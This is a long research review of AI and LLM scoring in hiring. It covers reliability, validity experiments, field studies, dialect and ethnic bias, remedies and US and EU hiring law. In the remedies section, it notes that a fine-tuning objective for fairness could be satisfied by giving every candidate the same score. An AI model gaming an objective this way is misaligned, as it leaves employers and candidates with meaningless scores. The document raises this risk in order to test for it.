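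One of the group's criticisms is less convincing. When the researchers required proficiency in Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French or Spanish, Manatal's score for the legal officer rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no languages. But English was one of the options, and a person could reasonably infer proficiency in it from a CV for a legal job in London.

Talenteria acknowledged some variability in its reply and pointed out that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It aims to limit this variability with clearer criteria, structured extraction of evidence and review by recruiters. The company says it has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and now lets recruiters override the score. Privacy International tested only free trial versions, so its figures may not describe the current product.

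### Do better qualifications raise the score?

A consistent score is useless if it does not respond to merit. Researchers have tested this with résumés, where they can make one candidate better without relying on anyone's taste. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues started with résumés that met every requirement of a real job advertisement. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so the better résumé in each pair had all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. They asked nine models to choose the better candidate or decline to choose. The table shows how often the models chose correctly. Where it gives two figures, each is for résumés written by a different LLM.

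| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The strongest models did well when the difference between candidates was large and made more mistakes when it was small, which is probably more common on a shortlist. Most of the mistakes were refusals to choose. GPT-5 picked the weaker candidate in only about a tenth of its errors. If that share also holds for candidates one qualification apart, it picked the wrong person in only 1% or 2% of those pairs. As long as the system passes the case to a person, a refusal only takes some of a recruiter's time, which is much less harmful than rejecting the better candidate.

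Performance was on average nine percentage points lower on real résumés from an online forum. It was also slightly lower when the résumés differed in soft skills such as curiosity (81%) than when they differed in educational credentials (85%). Interviewers ask about soft skills much more than about degrees, so interview answers may well be harder for models to judge than these résumés.

In the most recent of these studies, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked for the judgement in six forms. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, again adding or removing qualifications, and had 15 specialists check the intended order. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times.

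For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's scores changed with the résumé's qualifications, but its decisions to shortlist or reject did not. The model gave the basic résumé an average of 72 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. The model shortlisted all three versions every time.

Checklists did not fully solve this. When the models had to check the résumé for evidence of each qualification listed in the prompt, all four reliably detected additions. But the rate at which they detected that a required qualification was missing ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer who relies on a checklist to enforce requirements should test the model on candidates who fail them, because testing only qualified candidates would not reveal these misses.

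The models' comparisons depended on the order of the résumés. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second, and two chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. The models could also declare a tie, so these results do not establish Roy and colleagues' inference that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win. When the models picked from four candidates, they chose the strongest most often when that candidate was listed last. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order within each pair, which prevents an order effect from favouring one side, but the effect still adds errors to the results.

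Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with protected castes and tribes, but they point to large individual differences, such as scores of 55 and 78 for the same résumé under the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. Random variation could explain these differences, because they are striking cases picked from thousands of scores and similar ones occurred in the opposite direction.

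### Which remedies work

Averaging *k* independent runs divides the random variance by *k*. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that an average of ten ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 would have an ICC of about 0.66 on the ten model answers, compared with 0.16 for one rating. Talenteria's ten scores for the legal officer's CV suggest a standard deviation of about 0.56 points, which would fall to about 0.18 for an average of ten. The figures for averages of ten are calculated and have not been tested, but the principle is well established.

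Averaging repeated ratings does not remove a consistent bias. Kondapally and colleagues took the majority rating from five runs, and Törnberg repeated each judgement up to 50 times, and both still found large dialect gaps. An employer who averages ten scores gets a more precise estimate of the score the model tends to give the candidate, but that score still includes the effect of the candidate's dialect.

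Averaging scores from several models can also cancel out their individual quirks. Treating an alpha of 0.52 as the reliability of one model gives a reliability of about 0.76 for an average of three, but the nine-model audit did not test such an average against human ratings. Adding more models also would not have removed the biases they share. All seven models in the hedging experiment rated confident answers higher, and all 19 in Törnberg's study rated speakers of African American Vernacular English as less hireable.

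There is better direct evidence for finer scales. In the résumé experiments of Roy and colleagues, scores from 0 to 100 responded to changes in qualifications most often, followed by scores from 1 to 5 and then yes-or-no decisions. However, numerical scores need a cutoff, which depends on the model. The cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlist decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A finer scale also gives irrelevant details more room to affect the score. Tan and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 100 and still found differences between ethnic groups.

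Changing the instructions helps only a little. Kharchenko and colleagues told the models not to penalise hedging, which reduced the average gap from 0.67 to 0.60. Adding examples and asking the models to explain their reasoning reduced it to 0.52, but two of the seven models ended up with a larger gap than they started with. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation could increase group differences. When comparing candidates in pairs, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results so that neither candidate benefited from position.

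Fine-tuning had the largest effect on hedging. Kharchenko and colleagues trained five of their models to give hedged and confident versions the same score, and the average gap fell to 0.23. They report a 66% reduction, but this compares five models after training with seven models before training. For the same five models, the reduction is 59%. Kondapally and colleagues used similar training against dialect bias. The training reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated texts one at a time, but did not do so consistently when the model rated them side by side.

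The hedging study's training objective rewards a model for giving the hedged and confident versions of an answer equal scores, but not for giving better answers higher scores. A model could therefore satisfy it by giving every candidate the same score. After training a model this way, developers need to repeat the tests with added and removed qualifications to check that it still scores the better candidate higher.

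## Field experiments and job outcomes

In the résumé experiments, the researchers knew which candidate was better because they had added or removed the qualifications themselves. After a real interview, nobody knows this until the candidate has spent time in the job. Until then, an interviewer's rating is a prediction, and a model that matches it will share its errors.

### How well interviews predict job performance

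The most widely cited current estimate of the criterion validity of structured interviews is a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). No other common selection method had a higher estimate in that paper, and the estimate for unstructured interviews was only 0.19. With a correlation of 0.42, about 64% of candidates in the top half on the interview would also be in the top half on performance, if both measures follow a normal distribution. The 0.42 is an average across settings that differ widely, and in most of them the validity of a structured interview is probably between 0.2 and 0.65.

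The previous standard figure for structured interviews, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, was 0.51. The debate over the two figures is about people whom employers never hired. An employer has performance data only for those who got the job. If the interview helped to select them, their interview scores are more alike than those of all applicants, which lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for this with the formula

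*r*(corrected) = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among employees and *u* is the standard deviation of interview scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If *r* is 0.30 and *u* is 1.43, the corrected correlation is 0.41.

But in many validity studies, the people interviewed already work for the company, which may have hired them by some other method. Their interview scores may vary almost as much as applicants' scores, in which case the correct estimate is close to 0.30. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had applied large corrections to such studies without good evidence. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that the range of scores can be substantially narrowed in these studies too, so leaving out the correction makes the estimates too low. Whether to correct matters less for structured interviews than for cognitive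 ability tests, whose estimated validity fell from 0.51 to 0.31. By either side's estimates, even good interviews only partly predict job performance.

Agreement with interviewers therefore puts only loose limits on how well a model predicts performance. If interviewers' ratings correlate with performance at *a* and with the model's scores at *b*, the model's own correlation with performance must lie between

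*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If interviewers' ratings correlate with job performance at 0.42 and a model's ratings correlate with interviewers' at 0.6, the model's correlation with performance could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.98. Even if the model correlates with interviewers at 0.9, the range is −0.02 to 0.77. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but a model that agrees moderately well with interviewers could be much better or much worse than they are at picking good employees.

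### Who asked, who scored and who decided

Three recent field experiments followed real applicants beyond the interview. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The main experiment in *Better Together* (2025), by Aka, Palikot and colleagues, had about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications.

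The AI did a different job in each of these studies, though news reports tend to describe them all as tests of AI in hiring.

| Study | Who asked the questions | Who scored the answers | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | An AI voice agent or a recruiter | Recruiters | Recruiters |
| Aka and colleagues | An AI interviewer | The same AI system, in a report for recruiters | Recruiters chose finalists, then hiring managers decided |
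| Avery and colleagues | A recording platform with set questions, or a live interviewer | A trained model and recruiters, separately | The paper reports no hiring decisions |

An AI's score alone did not decide who got a job in any of these studies. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 works on AI in recruitment, and none established that a system could safely make final hiring decisions by itself.

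### Better interviews or better ratings

The Philippine experiment is the largest of the three, but it tested the AI only as an interviewer. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions was hiring for large US and European companies, and the jobs required fluent English. The firm randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to the AI voice agent, 13,557 to a recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The agent and the recruiters followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. The agent told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the interview recording, transcript and test results.

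| Outcome per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. Many of the firm's recruiters had expected the opposite. Of those surveyed, 48% predicted lower retention with the AI interviewer and only 13% predicted higher.

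The additional hires don't seem to have been worse employees. Among people who started the job, 82% in both groups were still there a month later, so the gain in retention came from more people starting. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of those hired.

The voice agent in the study only collected answers, and recruiters judged them in every group. The results therefore show that an AI can conduct a useful interview, but not that it can rate one. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* nevertheless presents the study as an evaluation of "machine screening" and describes voice agents as better than people at detecting signals relevant to hiring.

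It is also unclear why the AI interviews led to more offers. 50% of them covered at least ten topics, compared with 25% of human interviews, so recruiters may have had more information about applicants. However, recruiters ended many more of their own interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the job, which lowers the number of topics covered without making the interview worse.

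Recruiters may also have scored the AI's interviews more generously. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave these an average of 2.01 and their own interviews 1.90, although applicants in the AI group did no better on the tests. The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted. But if they had simply lowered their standards, the additional hires should have been more likely to quit, and they were not.

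Recruiters also gave the interview less weight when the AI had conducted it. With test results held constant, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9 percentage points after a human interview and by 4 after an AI one. With more controls, the figures were 10 and 7 points. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the AI had collected much better information, but recruiters may trust an interview more when they were present.

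The AI's own ratings played a larger part in the developer experiment. The company micro1, which makes the system and employs two of the researchers, randomly assigned 70% of applicants to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. The AI rated each required skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. Recruiters used its report to choose 35 finalists, and chose another 35 from the remaining applicants using résumés and an automated résumé score. Interviewers then interviewed all 70 finalists without knowing which group each came from.

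Nineteen of the 35 finalists from the AI group passed (54%), compared with 12 of the 35 from the résumé group (34%). This difference of seven people is weak evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 43 percentage points. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics raises the estimated difference from 20 to 26 points and makes it statistically significant.

Aka and colleagues later added an experiment that comes closer to testing the report itself. Candidates for four kinds of technical job all completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomly varied whether recruiters saw the report. Finalists chosen with the report again passed about 20 percentage points more often. There were only 140 finalists, so this estimate is also imprecise. The report also contained the video and transcript, so recruiters could have learned as much from the candidates' answers as from the AI's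 ratings.

Some evidence suggests that the AI's ratings contain information that a résumé lacks. Using micro1's past data, the researchers predicted who would pass the final interview, first from résumé scores and background details and then with the AI's ratings added. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen candidate who passed gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen one who failed. Adding the ratings raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other jobs. The data cover only candidates whom recruiters had advanced after an AI interview, so the result may not hold for all applicants.

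These results show that the AI's ratings help predict a human interviewer's decision, which is another form of agreement with people. However, a candidate who passes another human interview won't necessarily do the job well.

### The same interviews scored by a model and by recruiters

Avery and colleagues had a model and professional recruiters score the same interviews, then checked what happened to the candidates. The main comparison covers 1,019 applicants who recorded answers to five questions by video or audio. Four experienced recruiters scored the recordings, usually one recruiter per candidate, and the model scored the transcripts on the same criteria.

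The model is a commercial product that works much like HireVue's models, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and ridge regression fitted to human ratings. The results are therefore evidence about trained scoring models and may not hold for an LLM such as GPT-5 prompted zero-shot.

The model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the recruiters' scores. On 100 interviews that all four recruiters rated, the recruiters' scores had a correlation of 0.66 with one another. The model thus agreed with the recruiters considerably less than another recruiter would have, though part of the gap may arise because the model did not receive voices or faces.

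About a year after the applications, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for around 80% of the candidates. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome changed, in percentage points, when a candidate's score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome on LinkedIn | Model's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| Found work after being unemployed | +7.9 | +1.2 |
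| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The model's scores seem to have differed from the interviewers' ratings and predicted who found a new job better than those ratings did. But they did not predict it well, explaining 2% of the variation. About 44% of the candidates found a new job or role. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 50% of the candidates in the model's top half and 38% in its bottom half would have done so, compared with 47% and 41% for the recruiters' halves.

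The evidence that the model predicted success better than people is weaker than Avery and colleagues' phrase "substantially better" suggests. When they entered the model's score and the human score into one equation, the difference between the two effects had a *p*-value of about 0.08 for a new job and 0.05 for leaving unemployment. The difference was clearly significant only for senior job titles, an outcome they had not preregistered. Many candidates with senior titles may have held them before the interview, in which case the score did not predict that outcome.

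Noise in the recruiters' scores explains only a little of the gap. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging four recruiters' scores would raise reliability from 0.66 to about 0.89. This would raise the effect of their scores on finding a new job from 3.9 to about 4.5 percentage points, still well below the model's 7.2.

The recruiters also seem to have relied heavily on first impressions. Their scores for each later answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with around 0.5 for the model. Adding the later answers improved the model's predictions but hardly changed the recruiters'. The recruiters' scores were also less predictive later in the day. There were only four recruiters, though, so these patterns could reflect individual habits.

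A larger problem is that a new job on LinkedIn shows that another employer wanted the candidate, or that the candidate wanted to move, but not how well the person worked. Many employers use automated interviews, and the platform in this study served most of the largest US companies, so some candidates may have found jobs because a similar model scored them highly elsewhere. The model's score would then predict success partly because other employers relied on similar scores.

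The developer experiment shows another way this outcome can mislead. Five months after the experiment, 23% of people who passed the AI interview reported a new job, compared with 18% of those with the top résumé score. This gap is weak evidence for the AI's ratings, because 21% of people who completed the AI interview and failed it also had a new job, which was not significantly different from the rate among those who passed. Among people who never completed it, the figure was 16%. Finishing a long interview probably takes motivation, which may have predicted a new job better than the AI's verdict did.

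Neither study includes job performance as measured by supervisors or sales figures. The study of leaders' written answers also used career progress instead. The Philippine experiment comes closest so far, with data on retention and productivity, but people did the scoring.

### Ethnic groups, languages and countries

The model and the recruiters in the US study also ranked groups of candidates differently. On a common scale with an average of zero, Black, Hispanic and Native American or Pacific Islander candidates averaged 0.19 standard deviations higher than White and Asian candidates in the model's scores, but 0.14 lower in the recruiters'. Women also did better with the model and men with the recruiters.

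The differences would have affected which candidates advanced. Black, Hispanic and Native American or Pacific Islander candidates made up 37% of the model's top quarter and 30% of the recruiters'. Women made up about 52% of the model's top quarter and 37% of the recruiters'. The paper's comparison of the top tenth, where the gaps look larger, is not a fair one because so many candidates had the same recruiter score that the recruiters' "top 10%" contained the same people as their top quarter.

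These figures do not show which rater was fairer. If the recruiters had underrated Black and Hispanic candidates, those candidates should have done better afterwards than White and Asian candidates with the same recruiter score. A rough check using the paper's appendix suggests they did not. At a recruiter score of 3 out of 5, Black and Hispanic candidates were about 2 percentage points less likely to get a new job than White and Asian candidates, and at the model's average score they were about 3 points less likely. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Discrimination by other employers could also have made it harder for underrated candidates to get a job.

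The recruiters' background may also matter. The paper gives their working hours in "IST", which probably means Indian Standard Time. If recruiters in India were rating applicants in America, some of their disagreement with the model may have been cultural, and American recruiters might have agreed with it at a different rate. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

In the developer experiment, the AI rated 21% of those who completed its interview Not Familiar with at least one required skill they had listed. Aka and colleagues treat this as exaggeration and report that it was more common in lower-income countries. Applicants there may exaggerate more, but the AI may also have interpreted their answers less accurately or rated an unfamiliar way of explaining things as a lack of knowledge.

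An outside expert reviewed 60 transcripts and agreed with 96.1% of the AI's skill ratings, which is somewhat reassuring. In every disagreement, the AI had been more lenient. The agreement rate is much higher than other studies found for hireability, but it is easier to judge whether somebody knows JavaScript than whether to hire them. The rate may also be too high if the expert could see the AI's ratings during the review. And if speech recognition had garbled an answer, the expert would have read the same garbled text as the AI.

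The Philippine experiment cannot compare cultures because it took place in one country, but it suggests that language ability affects who chooses an AI interviewer. When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the English test, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. If an employer offers this choice, the two groups will probably differ before anyone scores them, so a gap between their interview scores is not evidence about the interviewer.

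### How candidates react to an AI interviewer or rater

A rating also depends on what candidates choose to say, which can change when they know an AI is involved. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran a series of studies with more than 13,000 people. Participants who believed an AI would assess them emphasised their analytical qualities more, and their intuition and emotions less, than those who expected a person. The first group seems to have assumed that an AI gives the most weight to analytical qualities.

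This could be a problem for ratings validated on people who thought a human would judge them. Suppose a model learned to score empathy from interviews in which nurses talked freely about comforting patients. If later applicants leave out such stories because they expect an AI to ignore them, the model will give these applicants low empathy scores even though they may well be empathetic.

If this lowered every candidate's score equally, the employer would only need to adjust the pass mark. But candidates are likely to differ in what they believe about AI and in how much they adapt. If these differences are unrelated to job performance, they add noise to the scores. Suppose a model's scores correlated at 0.6 with human ratings, and candidates' adjustments then added a quarter to the variance of its scores. The correlation would fall to 0.6 / √1.25, or about 0.54. The problem would be worse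 if one cultural group adapted more than another, because its average score would also shift.

In the Philippine transcripts, applicants who spoke to the AI asked fewer questions and used fewer short signals of attention than those who spoke to a person. In human interviews, applicants who did more of either tended to get fewer job offers. A rating model trained on conversations between people could therefore give applicants higher scores after an AI interview just because the AI had changed how they talked. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and technical failures affected another 7%.

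Some candidates drop out before answering any questions. In the US study, Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live interview on Zoom or no interview. Of those invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, compared with 68% for the live interview. In the group without an interview, 85% confirmed that they were still interested. The recorded format also deterred many of the applicants with the most experience and the best CV scores. Women's completion rate for recorded interviews was 5 percentage points lower than men's, but there was no similar pattern by race.

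Half of the recorded-interview group was told that an AI would evaluate them, and the other half that people would. Their completion rates differed by only 3 percentage points, which could be chance, so the AI rater was not the main reason applicants failed to complete the interview. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people, those who imagined a recorded interview thought the process was less fair and that more applicants had been invited. People who held either belief tended to say they were less willing to take part.

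Avery and colleagues do not report whether applicants who expected an AI rater answered differently from those who expected a human. They could check this with their data, because both the model and the recruiters scored everyone who completed the interview, whichever rater the applicant expected. If the model and the recruiters agreed less about applicants who expected an AI, or if the model's scores predicted those applicants' later jobs less well, then validating the model on people who expect a human rater would overstate how well it works in use.

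## What professional standards and law require of an interview score

The main hiring rules in the United States and the European Union do not require an employer to show that a model's scores agree with interviewers' ratings. US federal rules have mostly been about whether a selection procedure passes similar shares of each group and, if it does not, whether it is related to the job. Newer laws on AI in hiring add requirements for audits, documentation and human review. Psychologists' professional standards are broader than any of these, but they are not law.

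### What personnel psychologists expect

The main professional standard in the US is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in 2018 as an authoritative guide to employment testing. SIOP (2024) states that the *Principles* apply to all selection procedures, including those that use AI.

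Under this standard, validation means collecting evidence that supports how an employer uses a score. Agreement with trained interviewers can be part of that evidence, but the employer also needs a job analysis (a study of what people in the job do) and evidence linking the score to that work.

SIOP's 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments apply the same ideas to software. Scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when a candidate is assessed again, reflect job-related characteristics and be fair. Developers should also document their work well enough for others to audit it. For a zero-shot LLM, the documentation would have to include the exact model, prompt and settings, since GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-pro gave different grades to the same answers.

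Psychologists do not treat a gap in average scores as proof of bias. They usually check whether the same score goes with the same later performance in each group, by fitting

performance = α + β × score + γ × group + error.

If γ is zero, people with equal scores perform equally well on average, regardless of group. If Indian employees outperform British employees with the same interview score, the score underrated the Indian employees, even if every human interviewer agreed with it. Researchers also check whether β differs between groups. These tests need performance data on people from both groups, and few employers have enough. A study needs about 134 employees even to detect a correlation of 0.24 between score and performance with 80% power, and 0.24 is the correlation HireVue's models reached.

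### The four-fifths rule

The most important federal document is the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on workplace discrimination, adopted them jointly with three other agencies. The Guidelines cover any procedure an employer uses as a basis for hiring, so they apply to an interview score whether a person or a model produced it.

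Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a model scores 100 White and 50 Asian applicants, and 60 White and 20 Asian applicants reach the pass mark. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, and their ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold. If the model passed both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

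If six of ten White applicants and two of five Asian applicants pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more Asian pass would make both rates 60%. Under the Guidelines, when the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.

The ratio also depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and one group averages half a standard deviation lower than the other.

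| Share of the higher-scoring group that passes | Share of the lower-scoring group that passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 |

Scores that satisfy the rule when an employer uses them to remove the weakest tenth of candidates fail it badly when used to pick finalists. The Guidelines partly account for this, because evidence that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking candidates if ranking has a greater adverse impact.

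The four-fifths rule does not test accuracy, so a program that scored applicants at random would pass it in any large group. Because the Guidelines require a validity study only when there is adverse impact, an employer with similar pass rates across groups can comply without any evidence that the score is related to the job.

The agencies look first at the result of the whole hiring process. If it shows no adverse impact, they usually won't examine the interview stage separately, even if the interview score disadvantages one group and a later stage makes up for it. This policy covers only the agencies' own enforcement. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that people rejected at one stage can still sue over that stage even if the final result is balanced.

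An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can justify it with any of three kinds of study. A criterion-related study shows that scores correlate with important parts of job performance. A content study shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, as when applicants for a complaints desk respond to an angry customer. A construct study shows that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as conscientiousness, that matters for success in the job.

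Agreement with interviewers is not one of the three, though it could support a construct study by helping to show that a model measures conscientiousness. An overall hireability score for a generic role, like the one in Rao and colleagues' study, would be hard to defend with any of the three because there is no particular job to relate it to.

The Guidelines also state that employers should score candidates under standardised conditions. An employer who asks candidates different questions, or changes the model during a hiring round, will find it harder to meet that standard.

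### Federal rules in late 2026

The Guidelines may soon disappear. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that they are unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, which pressures employers to consider race. It also calls the validation rules far too burdensome, counting 34 "essential" requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

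The Office of Legal Counsel reads the law as presuming that selection procedures are job-related and requiring an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A challenger must prove that the practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.

This would remove most of the legal pressure to validate an interview score, since almost any employer can give a plausible reason for interviewing people. The part about alternatives could still matter for LLM raters. It is easy to run the same transcripts through another model or prompt, so a challenger with access to them could look for a version with a smaller gap between groups. But nobody can show that two versions are equally effective without data on how well each one works, and employers would have less reason to collect it.

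The opinion does not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 or stop private lawsuits over unequal results, according to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). The EEOC nevertheless plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Its proposal was at the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, so even on that timetable the Guidelines would still apply in December 2026.

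Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the official method for proving that a score is job-related, but an employer would still have to prove it if sued. The National Law Review considers it uncertain whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' principles, and warns employers against discarding their validation records. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted the Guidelines from its regulations in July 2026 but kept the requirements that hiring practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

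### State, city and European rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of everybody assessed, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. The employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't have to cover accuracy or job-relatedness.

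The audit compares people by sex and by race or ethnicity, which can hide a cultural gap. Suppose 55% of White candidates score above the median, as do 60% of Asian candidates who grew up in the US and 30% of those who grew up in India. If the two Asian groups are the same size, their combined rate is 45%, and its ratio to the White rate is 0.82, which looks acceptable. The ratio for the candidates who grew up in India is only 0.55.

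The federal Guidelines have the same weakness, because they require records only by sex and by broad racial and ethnic group, although Title VII also prohibits discrimination by national origin. Title VII does not list language as a protected category, so a candidate marked down for Indian English would have to connect the penalty to national origin. Federal guidance on that connection is shrinking. The EEOC has removed a section on English-only rules from its web page, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination as an Enforcement Priority*. The agency's 2026 agenda also included withdrawing the 1980 guidelines on national origin, which contain a presumption that English-only rules can violate Title VII.

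California offers clearer protection. Its civil rights regulations define national origin to include cultural and linguistic characteristics associated with a national group, and they prohibit discrimination based on an accent unless the accent materially interferes with the job. Since October 2025, they have also explicitly covered automated hiring systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and whether they tested a system for bias can count as evidence for or against them.

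Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, listed limited proficiency in English among the grounds of unlawful algorithmic discrimination. It also gave rejected candidates a right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and efforts to replace it with a narrower law continued that year, so the 2024 text may not match what employers are required to do.

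The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Their providers must state how accurate the systems are, examine the training and test data for bias, and make human oversight possible. The data must also suit the geographical and behavioural setting in which employers will use the system. A vendor that trained and tested a model only on American interviews would struggle to meet that requirement for candidates in Poland. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

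| Rules | Accuracy or job-relatedness | Group differences | Human review | Culture or language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Validity study if there is adverse impact | Pass rates by race, sex and ethnicity | No requirement | No separate group |
| New York City | No requirement | Published ratios by sex, race and ethnicity | No requirement | No separate group |
| California civil rights rules | Employer's defence if a practice disadvantages a group | Bias testing can count as evidence | No requirement | Included in national origin |
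| Colorado, 2024 text | Impact assessment | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | On appeal, where feasible | Limited English proficiency |
| EU AI Act | Provider states accuracy | Provider examines data for bias | Required | Data must suit the place of use |

An employer could comply with every row of this table without ever comparing the model's scores with interviewers' ratings.

### Do human reviewers correct a faulty score?

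Several of these rules depend on a person catching the model's mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee a system to have the competence, training and authority to do so. Under California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which larger employers must follow from January 2027, a person's involvement counts only if they can interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. New York City's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule people's conclusions, so having a human reviewer can take a tool outside the law.

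Experimental evidence suggests that human reviewers can adopt an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates using résumés, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The participants were not deciding about real jobs, and professional recruiters might be more careful.

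But professionals also put in less effort when they trust a system. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. Staff may therefore check less when their employer adopts a more accurate model.

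People who overrule a score are not always right. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. This result is a reason to record overrides of LLM interview scores and check how those hires turn out, although the study looked at a job test rather than an LLM's scores.

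How much of a model's error survives review depends on how much weight the reviewer gives the score. If the reviewer's final rating is

final = (1 − *w*) × own judgement + *w* × model's score,

and the model scores one group 0.4 points too low, the final ratings will be 0.4*w* points too low. With *w* at 0.5, half of the error remains, assuming the reviewer's own judgement is fair. The models' written comments are unlikely to lower *w* in the right cases, because in the experiments on hedging and non-native Japanese they rarely revealed what had lowered the score.

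Recruiters who review only the candidates above the pass mark can remove people the model overrated, but they will never see those it underrated. An employer worried about unfair rejections needs to have people rate a random sample of the rejected candidates before those raters see the model's scores.

### A study with interviewers from two countries

Comparing ratings across cultures requires a crossed design, in which interviewers from two countries each rate candidates from both. For India and the UK, researchers would recruit candidates of similar age and experience from each country, ask them the same questions and name a particular job. Some of the Indian candidates should have English as their first language, to help separate the effects of language and country.

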